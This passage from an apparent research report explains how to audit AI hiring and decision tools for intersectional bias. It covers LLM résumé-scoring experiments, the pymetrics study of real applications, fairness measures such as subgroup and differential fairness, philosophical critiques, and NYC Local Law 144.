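These percentages measure how often a group had an advantage, not how large the advantage was. They also depend on which names are used. Wilson and Caliskan found that changing how they matched names by how common they are could change whether Black or white names had the advantage in most checks.

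In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for 20 entry-level jobs from 0 to 100. Compared with white men who had similar qualifications, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, white women 0.223 points higher and Black men 0.303 points lower. These differences are small, but they could affect hiring. If employers hired everyone who scored 80 or more, about 35% of applicants would get a job. The chance would be 1.7 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men, and 1.4 points lower for Black men.

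An audit by race alone would have missed most of this. Black applicants as a whole scored only 0.074 points below white applicants, because the higher scores of Black women nearly cancelled out the lower scores of Black men. Adding the separate effects of race and gender would put Black women 0.08 points below white men, but Black women scored highest of all.

Both studies found Black men at a disadvantage, and VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, a summary of An and colleagues' later work, reports the same for leading models more generally. Other experiments had different results. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found that models slightly favoured women and applicants who were not white. They suggest this may come from the later stage of training, in which developers try to correct biases. Knowledge at Wharton's *How to detect bias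 in large language models* reports that the study covered 11 models and that the gaps were often just a few percentage points but persisted when the researchers changed the instructions.

The age of the model may explain part of the disagreement. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026 whether to call an applicant for a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of fictitious applicants, one with a typically Black name and one with a typically white name, for real job postings. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, selected white applicants 2.12 percentage points more often, almost the same as the 2.1-point gap in a large field experiment with human employers. Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant difference.

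Results for gender changed in a similar way. GPT-3.5 selected men 1.92 points more often than women. Of the 12 newer models tested on gender, ten favoured women and two showed no significant difference. One of those two, GPT-5.4-mini, also had no significant gap on race.

The age of the model cannot be the whole explanation, because An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 and found that it favoured women. An and colleagues asked for a score, whereas Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no, and the instructions also differed. Gao and colleagues created applicants in all four combinations of race and gender but published only the overall gaps by race and by gender, which could be zero even if a model treated the four groups differently. For example, if a model selected Black women 2 points more often than white women, and Black men 2 points less often than white men, the overall racial gap would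 be zero with equal numbers of men and women.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave each of 2,484 résumés 12 identities, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary. The estimates were 0.98% to 2.82% higher for men on average, and they were higher for men in every ethnic group. Differences between ethnic groups varied more from model to model than the gender difference did.

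The men's and women's versions of these résumés differed in wording as well as names, with words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Where the name, title and pronouns had a measurable effect, they accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap. GPT-4o-mini's results varied greatly with the task. When acting as a recruiter in this experiment, it estimated salaries $899 higher for men, but in Gao and colleagues' test it selected women for interview 1.85 percentage points more often.

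| Experiment | Models | Task | Who did worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 3 embedding models | Match résumés to a job description | Black men |
| An and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Score from 0 to 100 | Black men |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 11 language models | Rate applicants | White men, slightly |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Select for interview | Black applicants; women |
| Gao and colleagues | 13 newer models | Select for interview | White applicants; men (some models show no gap) |
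| Keita and colleagues | 5 language models | Estimate a salary | Women in all six ethnic groups |

No group did worst in every experiment. Black men did worst in the two experiments that published selection results or scores for each combination of race and gender, but both tested models from 2024 or earlier.

Comparing groups with one another can also miss a penalty they share. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared named résumés with identical ones that had no name. For one underqualified candidate, a Gemini model rated the named résumés lower, regardless of whether the name suggested a man or a woman, or a Black, Hispanic or white applicant.

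### Four million real job applications

Fictitious résumés show how a model responds to a name, but real applicants differ in many other ways. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the applicants had played online games, made by the company pymetrics, that measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each position, the company trained a model to distinguish the employer's current staff from other players. On average, the models recommended 58.2% of a position's applicants, and employers usually rejected the rest.

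Across all positions, the selection rate was 58.3% for white applicants and 52.5% for Black applicants. The *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, was 0.90 for Black applicants. Under the four-fifths rule, a US guideline, a ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation, so the models appear to pass.

However, US guidelines apply to each position separately, and in the combined figures, positions where a group did well had offset those where it did badly. Bommasani and colleagues counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested. Of the 772 positions they could check for Black applicants, 82 (10.6%) met both conditions, and these received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions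 had adverse impact, and these received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

An appendix reports results for combinations of race and gender. In the overall figures, the effects of race and gender nearly add up:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Black | 52.0% | 53.0% |
| Asian | 54.1% | 51.9% |

Adding the separate effects of race and gender gives a predicted selection rate of 51.9% for Black women and 54.0% for Asian women. The actual rates differ from these predictions by only one or two percentage points. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that disparities for these groups resemble those for their racial groups as a whole, regardless of gender.

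The results for separate positions show somewhat larger differences. Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women, and Black men sent 35.4% of theirs to positions with adverse impact against Black men. Comparing these figures with the 25.9% for all Black applicants is misleading, because the intersectional analysis measures each group against the combination of race and gender with the highest selection rate, and the highest rate among many small groups is likely to be higher than the highest among a few large ones.

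About 60% of applicants had no race on record, and Bommasani and colleagues excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported theirs. Fewer than half of the positions remained in the analysis for Black applicants. The researchers expect that they underestimated the total adverse impact as a result. They also had no information on how well anyone would have done the job, so the study shows unequal selection rates but cannot establish that the models misjudged anyone.

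Such a system can repeat a mistake about an applicant across several employers. Pymetrics stored game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, and some employers shared the same model. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, about 4% received no recommendations, more than expected by chance.

### Medical images and speech

In medicine, researchers can often compare a model's output with a diagnosis. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021) trained models to read chest X-rays and measured how often they classified a sick patient as healthy. The models made this error more often for patients from under-served groups, and more often still for some intersectional groups, such as Hispanic women. Software extracted the diagnoses from radiologists' reports, and its mistakes could explain part of the difference.

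Models can also fail groups that are not defined by demographics. Aslam and colleagues cite research by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020) on *hidden stratification*, in which high overall accuracy conceals poor results for a medically important subset of patients. For example, a model for detecting collapsed lungs did well on X-rays that showed a chest drain, a treatment for the condition, but worse on those of untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. An auditor who compared only demographic groups could have missed this difference.

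There is less evidence on speech recognition. Kolluri and colleagues' comparison of ethnic groups, described earlier, does not show how well a system transcribes deaf speakers. Even a result for deaf speakers in general might not hold for a deaf Indigenous woman like D.K., who filed a complaint about an automated video interview.

### Combinations too rare for these tests

The twelve applicants in the earlier example make up 0.012% of the population. A group that size would have submitted about 500 of the 4.2 million applications to pymetrics positions, or fewer than one for every three positions. Most of these applicants would have had no race on record. Even the largest data set on real hiring decisions therefore cannot show how a particular job's model treats such a group. Pooling all the positions could hide the problem again.

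The police test was too small to reveal much about combinations of three attributes. If about a quarter of the 60 Black women were aged 42 or over, like the volunteers as a whole, there were about 15 of them. The laboratory did not publish their results separately, but at a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate for everyone aged 42 or over was 0.1%, or about one false match in roughly 1,000 searches. At most about one of these can have involved an older Black woman, so nearly all the false matches for Black women must have involved younger ones. An auditor who assumed that older Black women shared the 9.9% rate would have been wrong about these volunteers, though 15 women are too few to establish the rate for older Black women in general.

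Experiments with fictitious résumés avoid this problem because researchers can write as many as they need for any combination, but few have tested attributes beyond race and gender. Keita and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 ranked a résumé lower when disability-related awards were added, but it varied only disability. None of the résumé experiments compared here combined disability with age and ethnicity. An auditor could do so cheaply and find out whether a hiring tool treats older disabled women from a small ethnic group differently. The auditor still could not tell whether these women's scores were too low, because fictitious applicants have no job performance to compare with their scores.

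## Choosing a measure of unfairness across combinations

Suppose a hiring tool recommends every Black man and every white woman who applies, and no Black women or white men. If the four groups are equally large, the selection rate is 50% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants. An auditor who compares rates by race and then by sex finds nothing wrong. The example comes from *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018), which named the problem *fairness gerrymandering*. The paper also reports similar violations in models trained on real data with ordinary methods, so the problem can arise without anyone intending it.

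Looking at the four combinations directly exposes the problem, but the auditor then has four rates, or 140 in a larger audit, and no overall assessment of unfairness. Several measures reduce such a list to one number, but which group fares worst can depend on the measure.

### Five measures on one table

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example of university admissions, with figures adapted from a medical study. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's figures.

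| Group | Applicants | Admitted | Selection rate | Gap from overall rate | Gap × group mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1, gender A | 87 | 81 | 93.1% | +12.8 points | 0.016 |
| Race 1, gender B | 270 | 234 | 86.7% | +6.4 points | 0.025 |
| Race 2, gender A | 263 | 192 | 73.0% | −7.3 points | 0.027 |
| Race 2, gender B | 80 | 55 | 68.8% | −11.5 points | 0.013 |
| Everyone | 700 | 562 | 80.3% | | |

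The university admits gender A more often within each race, but it admits gender B more often overall, by 82.6% to 78.0%, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2, which has lower admission rates. Someone who compared only the genders would get the direction of the difference wrong.

Write $r_g$ for the selection rate of group $g$, $r$ for the overall rate and $m_g$ for the group mass. The simplest measure is the *largest gap* between any two groups:

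$$\max_g r_g - \min_g r_g = 0.931 - 0.688 = 0.243.$$

The *worst-to-best ratio* is the impact ratio of the worst-off group, a kind of comparison that *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (2021) proposes for intersectional groups:

$$\frac{\min_g r_g}{\max_g r_g} = \frac{0.688}{0.931} = 0.74.$$

The same ratio is 0.94 between the two genders and 0.82 between the two races, so the university passes the four-fifths rule on each attribute alone but fails it on the combination.

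*Differential fairness*, which Foulds and colleagues propose, also uses ratios but applies them to every outcome, including rejection. Its value $\varepsilon$ is the largest log ratio between any two groups:

$$\varepsilon = \max_{y,\,g,\,g'} \ln \frac{P(y \mid g)}{P(y \mid g')}.$$

For admission, the log ratio between the best-off and worst-off groups is 0.30, above the four-fifths rule's equivalent limit of 0.22. For rejection it is 1.51, because the university rejects 31.3% of one group and 6.9% of the other. $\varepsilon$ is the larger of the two ratios, 1.51. Including rejections matters most when they are rare. A benefits agency that approves 99% of one group and 96% of another has an impact ratio of 0.97, but it refuses the second group four times as often.

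An auditor using any of these three measures only has to check the finest groups. A single-attribute group's rate is an average of the rates of the combinations inside it, so it can't fall outside their range. Foulds and colleagues prove this property for differential fairness. In their example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.23 for gender and 0.87 for race, both below the 1.51 for gender and race combined.

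*Subgroup fairness*, the measure of Kearns and colleagues, multiplies a group's distance from the overall rate by its mass. A tool satisfies it at tolerance $\gamma$ if

$$m_g \, |r_g - r| \le \gamma$$

for every group in a chosen collection. Among the four groups, the largest value is 0.027, for race 2 and gender A, although race 2 and gender B has the lowest selection rate. Multiplying the values by 700 shows why. At the overall rate, the first of these groups would have had 19 more places and the second only 9. The measure counts people. It also requires the auditor to list larger groups separately, since race 2 as a whole scores 0.041, more than either of its parts. In the version for error rates, the false positive rate replaces the selection rate, and the mass covers only those group members whose true outcome is negative.

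*Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* compares the people a tool accepts with the people it rejects:

$$\max_g \left| P(g \mid \text{accepted}) - P(g \mid \text{rejected}) \right|.$$

Race 2 makes up 44.0% of the admitted applicants and 69.6% of the rejected ones, a discrepancy of 0.256, which is the highest in the table. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proves that a group's discrepancy equals its subgroup fairness value divided by the product of the shares of all applicants admitted and rejected. For Race 2, that is 0.041 / (0.803 × 0.197). The divisor is the same for every group, so the two measures always identify the same worst group, and both depend on the group's size.

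### What weighting by size does

For the twelve older disabled women in the running example, multiplying the group mass by the 25-point gap gives a subgroup fairness value of

$$0.00012 \times 0.25 = 0.00003.$$

In experiments with the false positive version, Němeček and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.01 for four data sets and 0.005 for a fifth. The value for the twelve women is less than a hundredth of either tolerance, and the tool would still pass if it had rejected them all. At a tolerance of 0.01, it could reject all 2,000 applicants from their ethnic group and still pass, because 0.02 × 0.50 is 0.01. Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy gives the twelve a value of 0.00012, which is also too small to raise concern.

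Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap by its mass, or share of the population, for statistical reasons. A selection rate from 12 people is unreliable, but multiplying the gap by a tiny mass shrinks the error too. With enough data in total, an auditor can accurately estimate the weighted gap for every group in a suitably structured collection at once. Kearns and colleagues also point out that no measure can protect every possible group, since any imperfect model is wrong about everyone in the group of people it misjudged. Foulds and colleagues reject the weighting but acknowledge a moral case for it, because removing a disparity in a large group helps more people.

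They object that weighting by group size gives the least protection to minorities, who are often the people who suffer discrimination. In one of their examples, a tool gives the favourable outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The minority's subgroup fairness value is $0.7p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its share of the population. This value is 0.175 if the minority is half of the population but only 0.007 if it is 1%, although its members have the same 10% chance either way. The differential fairness value is 2.08 in both cases.

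Without weighting, however, chance differences in the smallest groups can determine the result. Suppose a tool ignored everyone's attributes and selected half of the applicants at random, and that 20 of the 140 groups had four members each. The chance that it would select nobody from at least one of those 20 groups is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^{20} \approx 72\%.$$

The worst-to-best ratio would then be 0 and $\varepsilon$ would be infinite, even though the tool treats all groups alike. Foulds and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a constant to each count. Adding one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection turns 0 out of 4 into 1 out of 6, and the log ratio between that rate and a 50% rate becomes 1.10. Adding a tenth of each instead makes it 3.04. Němeček and colleagues note that when there are many attributes, the choice of constant determines the measure's value.

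A significance test avoids the need to set a tolerance for the gap. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) test whether chance could plausibly explain a group's gap, given the group's size. They randomly split the COMPAS criminal justice data into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, a fixed limit of 10 points flagged unfairness in roughly half of the splits, while their test never did. They also found that no single tolerance for subgroup fairness could separate the statistically significant disparities from the rest. But when a test finds no violation in a tiny group, the reason is usually that there is too little data, so testing lets small groups pass much as weighting does.

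### Levelling down

All these measures compare groups with one another or with the average. A developer can therefore improve the result by treating the better-off groups worse, which philosophers call *levelling down*.

*Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) compares two hypothetical models by their true positive rates, the share of people with a good outcome whom the model correctly identifies. The first model identifies 50% of these people in its worst-off group and 60% in its best-off group. The second identifies 65% and 95%. Both groups do better under the second model, yet the first rates as fairer on the largest gap between these rates, the worst-to-best ratio and the log ratio.

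The same thing happened in trained models. One experiment used CelebA photographs to predict whether people were smiling, with groups defined by four attributes. A fairness method called FairGrad raised the false positive rate from 8% to 14% for the best-off group and from 36% to 39% for the worst-off group. Differential fairness nevertheless improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. That change is within the margin of error, but the measure did not show that both groups were worse off. Overall accuracy may not show this harm either, because with many groups, few people belong to the best-off or worst-off one.

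Fairness methods also helped the worst-off group less as the number of attributes grew. On CelebA, the best method beat ordinary training by 26 percentage points for that group when one attribute defined the groups, and by 3 points when four did.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that developers level down because it is mathematically convenient, and that no legal or ethical principle requires it. It calls for *levelling up*, or improving results for the groups that do badly, but concedes that this can be expensive, may need new data and is sometimes impossible. The argument is strongest where one group can gain without another losing, as with correct medical diagnoses. But if an employer will interview a fixed 50,000 people, lowering one group's selection rate raises another's.

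Maheshwari and colleagues propose a measure that accounts for levelling down, called $\alpha$-intersectional fairness. It is a weighted average of two quantities. The first, with weight $\alpha$, is the worst-off group's error rate. The second, with weight $1-\alpha$, grows as the best-off group's error rate falls further below the worst-off group's. They recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.75 when mistakes harm some groups more than others, 0.25 when the law requires similar outcomes, and 0.5 when there is no particular reason to choose either.

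In their example, though, the second model scores better on the measure only if $\alpha$ is above 0.81. At all three recommended settings, the model that is worse for both groups scores better. Maheshwari and colleagues suggest plotting the measure for every value of $\alpha$, which would reveal the conflict. A simpler safeguard is to report the worst-off group's error rate separately, before and after any change to the model.

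### Estimating combinations from single-attribute rates

Auditors sometimes have reliable rates for each attribute but too little data on the combinations. For this situation, *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (Molina and Loiseau, 2022) identifies conditions under which the single-attribute rates determine intersectional unfairness exactly. For other cases, it derives limits on that unfairness that hold with high probability.

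A simple case shows how an exact result can arise. If two attributes $a$ and $b$ are independent among all applicants, and also among the accepted ones, then Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{accepted} \mid a, b) = \frac{P(\text{accepted} \mid a)\,P(\text{accepted} \mid b)}{P(\text{accepted})}.$$

In the gerrymandering example, race and sex are independent among applicants, but every accepted woman is white and every accepted man is Black. The formula predicts a 50% acceptance rate for all four groups, when the true rates are 0% and 100%. It also fails on the admissions table, where race and gender are related among applicants. It wrongly predicts that applicants of race 2 and gender A will do worst and that those of race 1 and gender B will do best. The formula would have worked much better for the pymetrics applications, where the effects of race and gender were nearly additive. An auditor needs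 at least some data on the combinations to tell whether the formula will be accurate.

The general limits have a different weakness. They are useful for most people but don't protect someone whose combination is rare. Himmelreich and colleagues explain that Molina and Loiseau call a model *probably intersectionally fair* if the expected share of people who face more than a given level of discrimination is below a chosen threshold. If that threshold is 1%, up to 1,000 of the 100,000 applicants can face severe discrimination, and they could include all twelve women.

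### What a measure should do when groups are small

Himmelreich and colleagues propose three requirements for any measure of intersectional fairness. *Minimal justice* means the standard must not be lower for some groups, such as those with a history of discrimination. *Consistent conceptualisation* means the measure must apply one idea of fairness to everyone. *Incentive compatibility* means nobody should be able to improve the result by collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong.

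They argue that subgroup fairness violates minimal justice because it allows larger gaps for smaller groups. Molina and Loiseau's definition fails on consistency because it demands equality but exempts a small number of people. Requiring equal selection rates can reward deliberate mistakes, because even an employer who knew exactly which applicants would succeed might have to reject some of them to equalize the rates.

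Subgroup fairness can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate for one group. If the group is 1% of the data, the measure gives 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. If the developer collects more records and the group's share rises to 20%, overall accuracy falls to about 72%, the measure rises to about 0.11, and the model fails, even though it is no less accurate for anyone. An auditor can avoid this by taking the group's share from a census or a full list of applicants, which extra sampling does not change, but the measure would still allow larger accuracy gaps for smaller groups.

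Himmelreich and colleagues' own proposal replaces equality with *sufficiency*, the idea that every group should get good enough results. For a group of $n$ people with measured accuracy $a$, they calculate

$$a \pm 1.64\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair and uses the upper figure, while a "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and uses the lower one. In each case, the group with the lowest figure determines the result for the whole model. If a model is right about 9 people in a group of 12, the optimist can put its accuracy for that group at up to 95%, and the pessimist at 55%. If it is right about 900 people in a group of 1,200, the figures are 77% and 73%.

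Developers can't improve either figure by levelling down, that is, by making the model less accurate for the best-off group. The optimistic measure can still discourage data collection, because a developer with few records may prefer not to collect more. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this by training models on growing portions of standard data sets, and the optimistic figure generally rose as they added data. The formula fails for the smallest groups. If a group has one member and the model is right about her, the margin of error is zero and even the pessimistic figure is 100%. Himmelreich and colleagues present the two measures as illustrations, and an auditor would need a better way to calculate the margin of error for groups that small.

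### Kong's objection to equal rates

The philosopher Youjin Kong rejects the assumption that fairness across combinations is a matter of equal rates. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?* (2022), she argues that researchers have reduced intersectionality to splitting people by their attributes, when its main concern is how forms of oppression such as racism and sexism work together. In her account, face recognition fails Black women because underpaid workers collect mostly white and male faces, and development teams with few Black women don't notice. Equalising the error rates afterwards doesn't change how companies build these systems.

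Kong also sees a dilemma in the choice of groups. If auditors protect every combination, they have to keep dividing groups until only individuals are left. If they stop at groups with enough data, they make an arbitrary choice that leaves out some of the people most in need of protection, which she regards as another form of gerrymandering. Some groups are missing from the data altogether. She cites Sasha Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary traveller who went through American airport scanners whose operators had to select "male" or "female". Either choice could trigger an alarm, and nobody could compute a false alarm rate for nonbinary people from records that had no such category.

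Kong argues that equal rates across groups can be unfair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme, and it admits a third of each group, or ten men and one woman. By a 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned an American doctorate in philosophy. Kong thinks a fair programme might admit two or all three of the women. She calls the removal of bias from an algorithm *weak fairness*, and the use of algorithms to challenge oppression *strong fairness*. For example, a tool that predicts reoffending could be used to get people help with housing or addiction instead of to justify longer sentences.

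Foulds and colleagues have a partial answer to her first point. They want equal rates because they think racism, poverty and other disadvantages have shaped people's measured merit, so they start from the same view of society as Kong. But their measure still can't identify the cause of a disparity. If the hiring tool recommended three more of the twelve women, their selection rate would match everyone else's, but the supervisors' ratings used to train the tool would be as biased as before.

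Němeček and colleagues concede that neglecting small groups is a failing of technical approaches, but see merit in evaluating every group that has enough data. This seems right, provided the auditor lists the groups she could not assess and doesn't count them as having passed. Any inquiry into oppression, statistical or not, has to decide whose experience to examine.

Kong's admissions example is an argument about what the target should be. An auditor could use the same table of rates to measure progress towards a higher admission rate for Black women. Kong calls a more even distribution desirable, and she relies on measured error rates to show that face recognition fails Black women. She answers the complaint that she asks computer scientists to reform society by saying that they should share the work with other disciplines and with the people the algorithms affect.

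### Matching the measure to the decision

The choice depends on what the decision does to people and who has to prove what.

| Purpose of the audit | Suitable measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking selection for a fixed number of jobs or places | Worst-to-best ratio of selection rates | Very noisy if any group is small |
| Checking decisions where the harmful outcome is rare, such as fraud investigations | Differential fairness, or the ratio of rates of the harmful outcome | Depends on the smoothing constant in small groups |
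| Checking errors that developers can reduce for one group without harming another, such as missed diagnoses | Error rate of the worst-off group, against a minimum standard set in advance | Requires true outcomes |
| Searching thousands of groups for the disparity that affects the most people | Subgroup fairness or Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy | Passes almost any small group |
| Screening a tool when only single-attribute rates are available | Molina and Loiseau's limits | Can miss severe harm to a few people |

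The pessimistic version is a suitable minimum standard for decisions where a mistake could cause serious harm, because the developer has to show that the model works for each group. Few models will pass for a group of twelve people. When a model fails, the developer has to find more data or have people decide those cases. If staff act on the score itself, the score also needs to be calibrated within groups, which none of these measures tests.

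An auditor may want to know whether a model has widened a disparity already in its training data. To measure this, Foulds and colleagues subtract the $\varepsilon$ of the recorded outcomes from the $\varepsilon$ of the model's decisions. For an ordinary model trained on the COMPAS data, $\varepsilon$ was 0.90, 0.35 higher than in the data. A difference of zero would mean the model had not widened the disparity, but the recorded outcomes could still be unfair.

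For a rare combination, the auditor should publish the counts beside whichever measure she chooses, because readers can't tell from a value such as 0.00003 how large the gap is, how many people it affects or how little data there is. For example, she could write that the tool recommended 3 of 12 people and would have recommended 6 at the overall rate.

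## Choosing which combinations to examine and getting the data

A computer can calculate selection rates for all 415 intersectional groups in the hiring example almost instantly, but deciding which groups to investigate is harder, because even a fair tool will produce some alarming rates by chance in a list that long. An auditor can name a few groups before looking at the results, or have an algorithm search for the group that the tool treats worst. Either way, she needs records of people's attributes, which employers often lack and may not be allowed to collect or publish.

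### Naming groups in advance

An auditor can start with the attributes protected by discrimination law. In the United States these include race, sex, religion, national origin, disability and age from 40 upwards, and the EEOC recognises some combinations of them. She can find other groups to examine by learning how the tool works. If it transcribes video interviews, she has a reason to examine deaf applicants, and if it lowers scores for career gaps, disabled women are an obvious group to check. Complaints may reveal groups that lawyers and engineers would not have thought of.

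An auditor can interpret her results more easily if she names a few groups before seeing them. Some gaps are so large that chance would produce them in only one group out of 100. A fair tool is unlikely to show a gap that large in any of five groups, but should show about four among 415. With a short list, however, she will miss any badly treated group that nobody thought to include.

### New York City's Local Law 144

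New York City has written such a list into law. Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* web page of the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023.

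The department's rules require impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for every combination of the two. The categories come from federal employment reports, which use two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories, so an audit covers up to 14 combinations. That is enough to detect a tool that accepts only Black men and white women. But neither the federal reports nor the audits cover disability or age, so the tool's treatment of the twelve older disabled women would barely show in the results.

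An auditor may also leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The twelve women's ethnic group includes 1,000 women, who make up 1% of the applicants, so the auditor may omit even the ratio for those 1,000. The auditor must still justify the omission and publish the number of people in the category and their selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

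The 2% limit is a poor guide to which figures are reliable. An audit of 100,000 applicants can omit the ratio for a category of 1,999 people, even though that is enough people for a precise estimate, while an audit of 500 applicants has to report the ratio for a category of ten. Neither the law nor the rules set a minimum ratio for a tool.

Enforcement was weak in the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx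 (2025), says the department had trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. People who apply to those employers often don't know that a tool screened them, so they have no reason to complain.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026, the department had a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division for complex investigations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list the automated employment tools they use. A law in New York City Council's *Local Laws of the City of New York for the Year 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits,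 but they would still omit disability and age.

### Turning the search into a prediction problem

A search algorithm needs only a list of attributes to look for badly treated groups, so the auditor doesn't have to name the groups in advance. Kearns and colleagues showed that this search is equivalent to a familiar task in machine learning.

1. She takes each applicant's protected attributes, such as sex, age band, ethnicity and disability, and ignores everything else in the application.
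2. She labels each applicant with the tool's decision, 1 for recommended and 0 for rejected.
3. She trains a simple rule to predict the decision from the protected attributes alone.
4. If the rule beats guessing, the people for whom it predicts 1 have a different selection rate from everyone else, and she has found a group to examine.

For a tool that recommends half of all applicants, the link between the rule's accuracy and the group's treatment is exact. If the rule predicts 1 for the members of group $g$ and 0 for everyone else, then

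$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\,m_g\,(r_g - r).$$

The last part of the formula is plus or minus twice the subgroup fairness value. In the gerrymandering example, the rule "predict 1 for women" is right half the time, no better than a coin toss, while "predict 1 for white women" is right 75% of the time because it errs only on Black men. To search for unequal false positive rates, the auditor runs the same procedure only on people whose true outcome was negative.

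She doesn't need to see the tool's code or its other inputs. But the method has the same weakness as subgroup fairness. A rule that predicts rejection for the twelve women and acceptance for everyone else gets 50,006 of the 100,000 decisions right, six more than a rule that predicts acceptance for everyone. Singling out the women therefore adds almost no accuracy, and an algorithm that searches for accurate rules could easily miss them.

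### Why the search is hard in the worst case

With four attributes, the auditor can check every group. For each of $d$ yes-or-no attributes, a group's definition can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the attribute, so there are $3^d$ possible definitions. That is about 387 million for 18 attributes and 12 billion billion for 40.

Kearns and colleagues proved that a fast and reliable search for unfairly treated groups could also be used for *agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that beats guessing when no available rule fits the data perfectly. The reverse is also true. Computer scientists have strong theoretical reasons to think that no fast method can always do agnostic learning, even for rules as simple as "woman and over 55 and disabled", so probably no fast search can always find unfairly treated groups either.

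The result concerns the worst possible data, and real data may be easier to search. Learning algorithms such as logistic regression often find good rules for problems that are intractable in theory, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to search a data set with 18 protected attributes. If such a search finds a group that is treated differently, the auditor can verify the disparity by counting, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a group.

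Němeček and colleagues avoid this uncertainty with *mixed-integer optimisation*, which finds the group with the highest unfairness value in the data and proves that no other group exceeds it. In the worst case its running time grows exponentially, though they note that the software has become about 22% more efficient each year, excluding gains from faster computers. They also search for groups that a reader can describe in a phrase. By contrast, the linear rules in Kearns and colleagues' experiment give each attribute a weight and include everyone whose total passes a threshold, so the result can mix parts of several groups.

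### The conditional bias scan

*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (Boxer, McFowland and Neill, 2026) proposes a method called the *conditional bias scan*. The auditor chooses a class of people she wants to protect, and the scan searches for the part of that class that fares worst against comparable outsiders. For the hiring tool, she might choose disabled applicants. The scan first estimates how the tool would have treated each of them if disability made no difference. It does this by fitting a model to non-disabled applicants, giving more weight to those whose other attributes resemble those of disabled applicants.

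It then looks for a subgroup whose actual results differ most from these expectations. Let $y_i$ be 1 if the tool recommended person $i$ and 0 if it didn't, and let $p_i$ be the expected probability. The score of a subgroup $S$ is

$$F(S) = \max_q \sum_{i \in S} \left[ y_i \ln q - \ln(1 - p_i + q\,p_i) \right],$$

where $q$ is the factor by which the subgroup's odds of a recommendation differ from the expected odds. The score measures how much better the data fit a biased tool than an unbiased one. The scan doesn't calculate it for every subgroup. It improves one attribute at a time, choosing the best set of values for age, then for ethnicity and so on until the score stops rising, and repeats this from many random starting points. For an attribute with four values, it has to try at most 7 of the 15 possible sets.

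Finally, the scan checks whether chance could explain the highest score. It shuffles the labels that mark who belongs to the protected class, searches the shuffled data in the same way, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled data sets produce a score as high as the real one, the result is statistically significant. Because each shuffled data set goes through the whole search, the test accounts for the number of groups examined.

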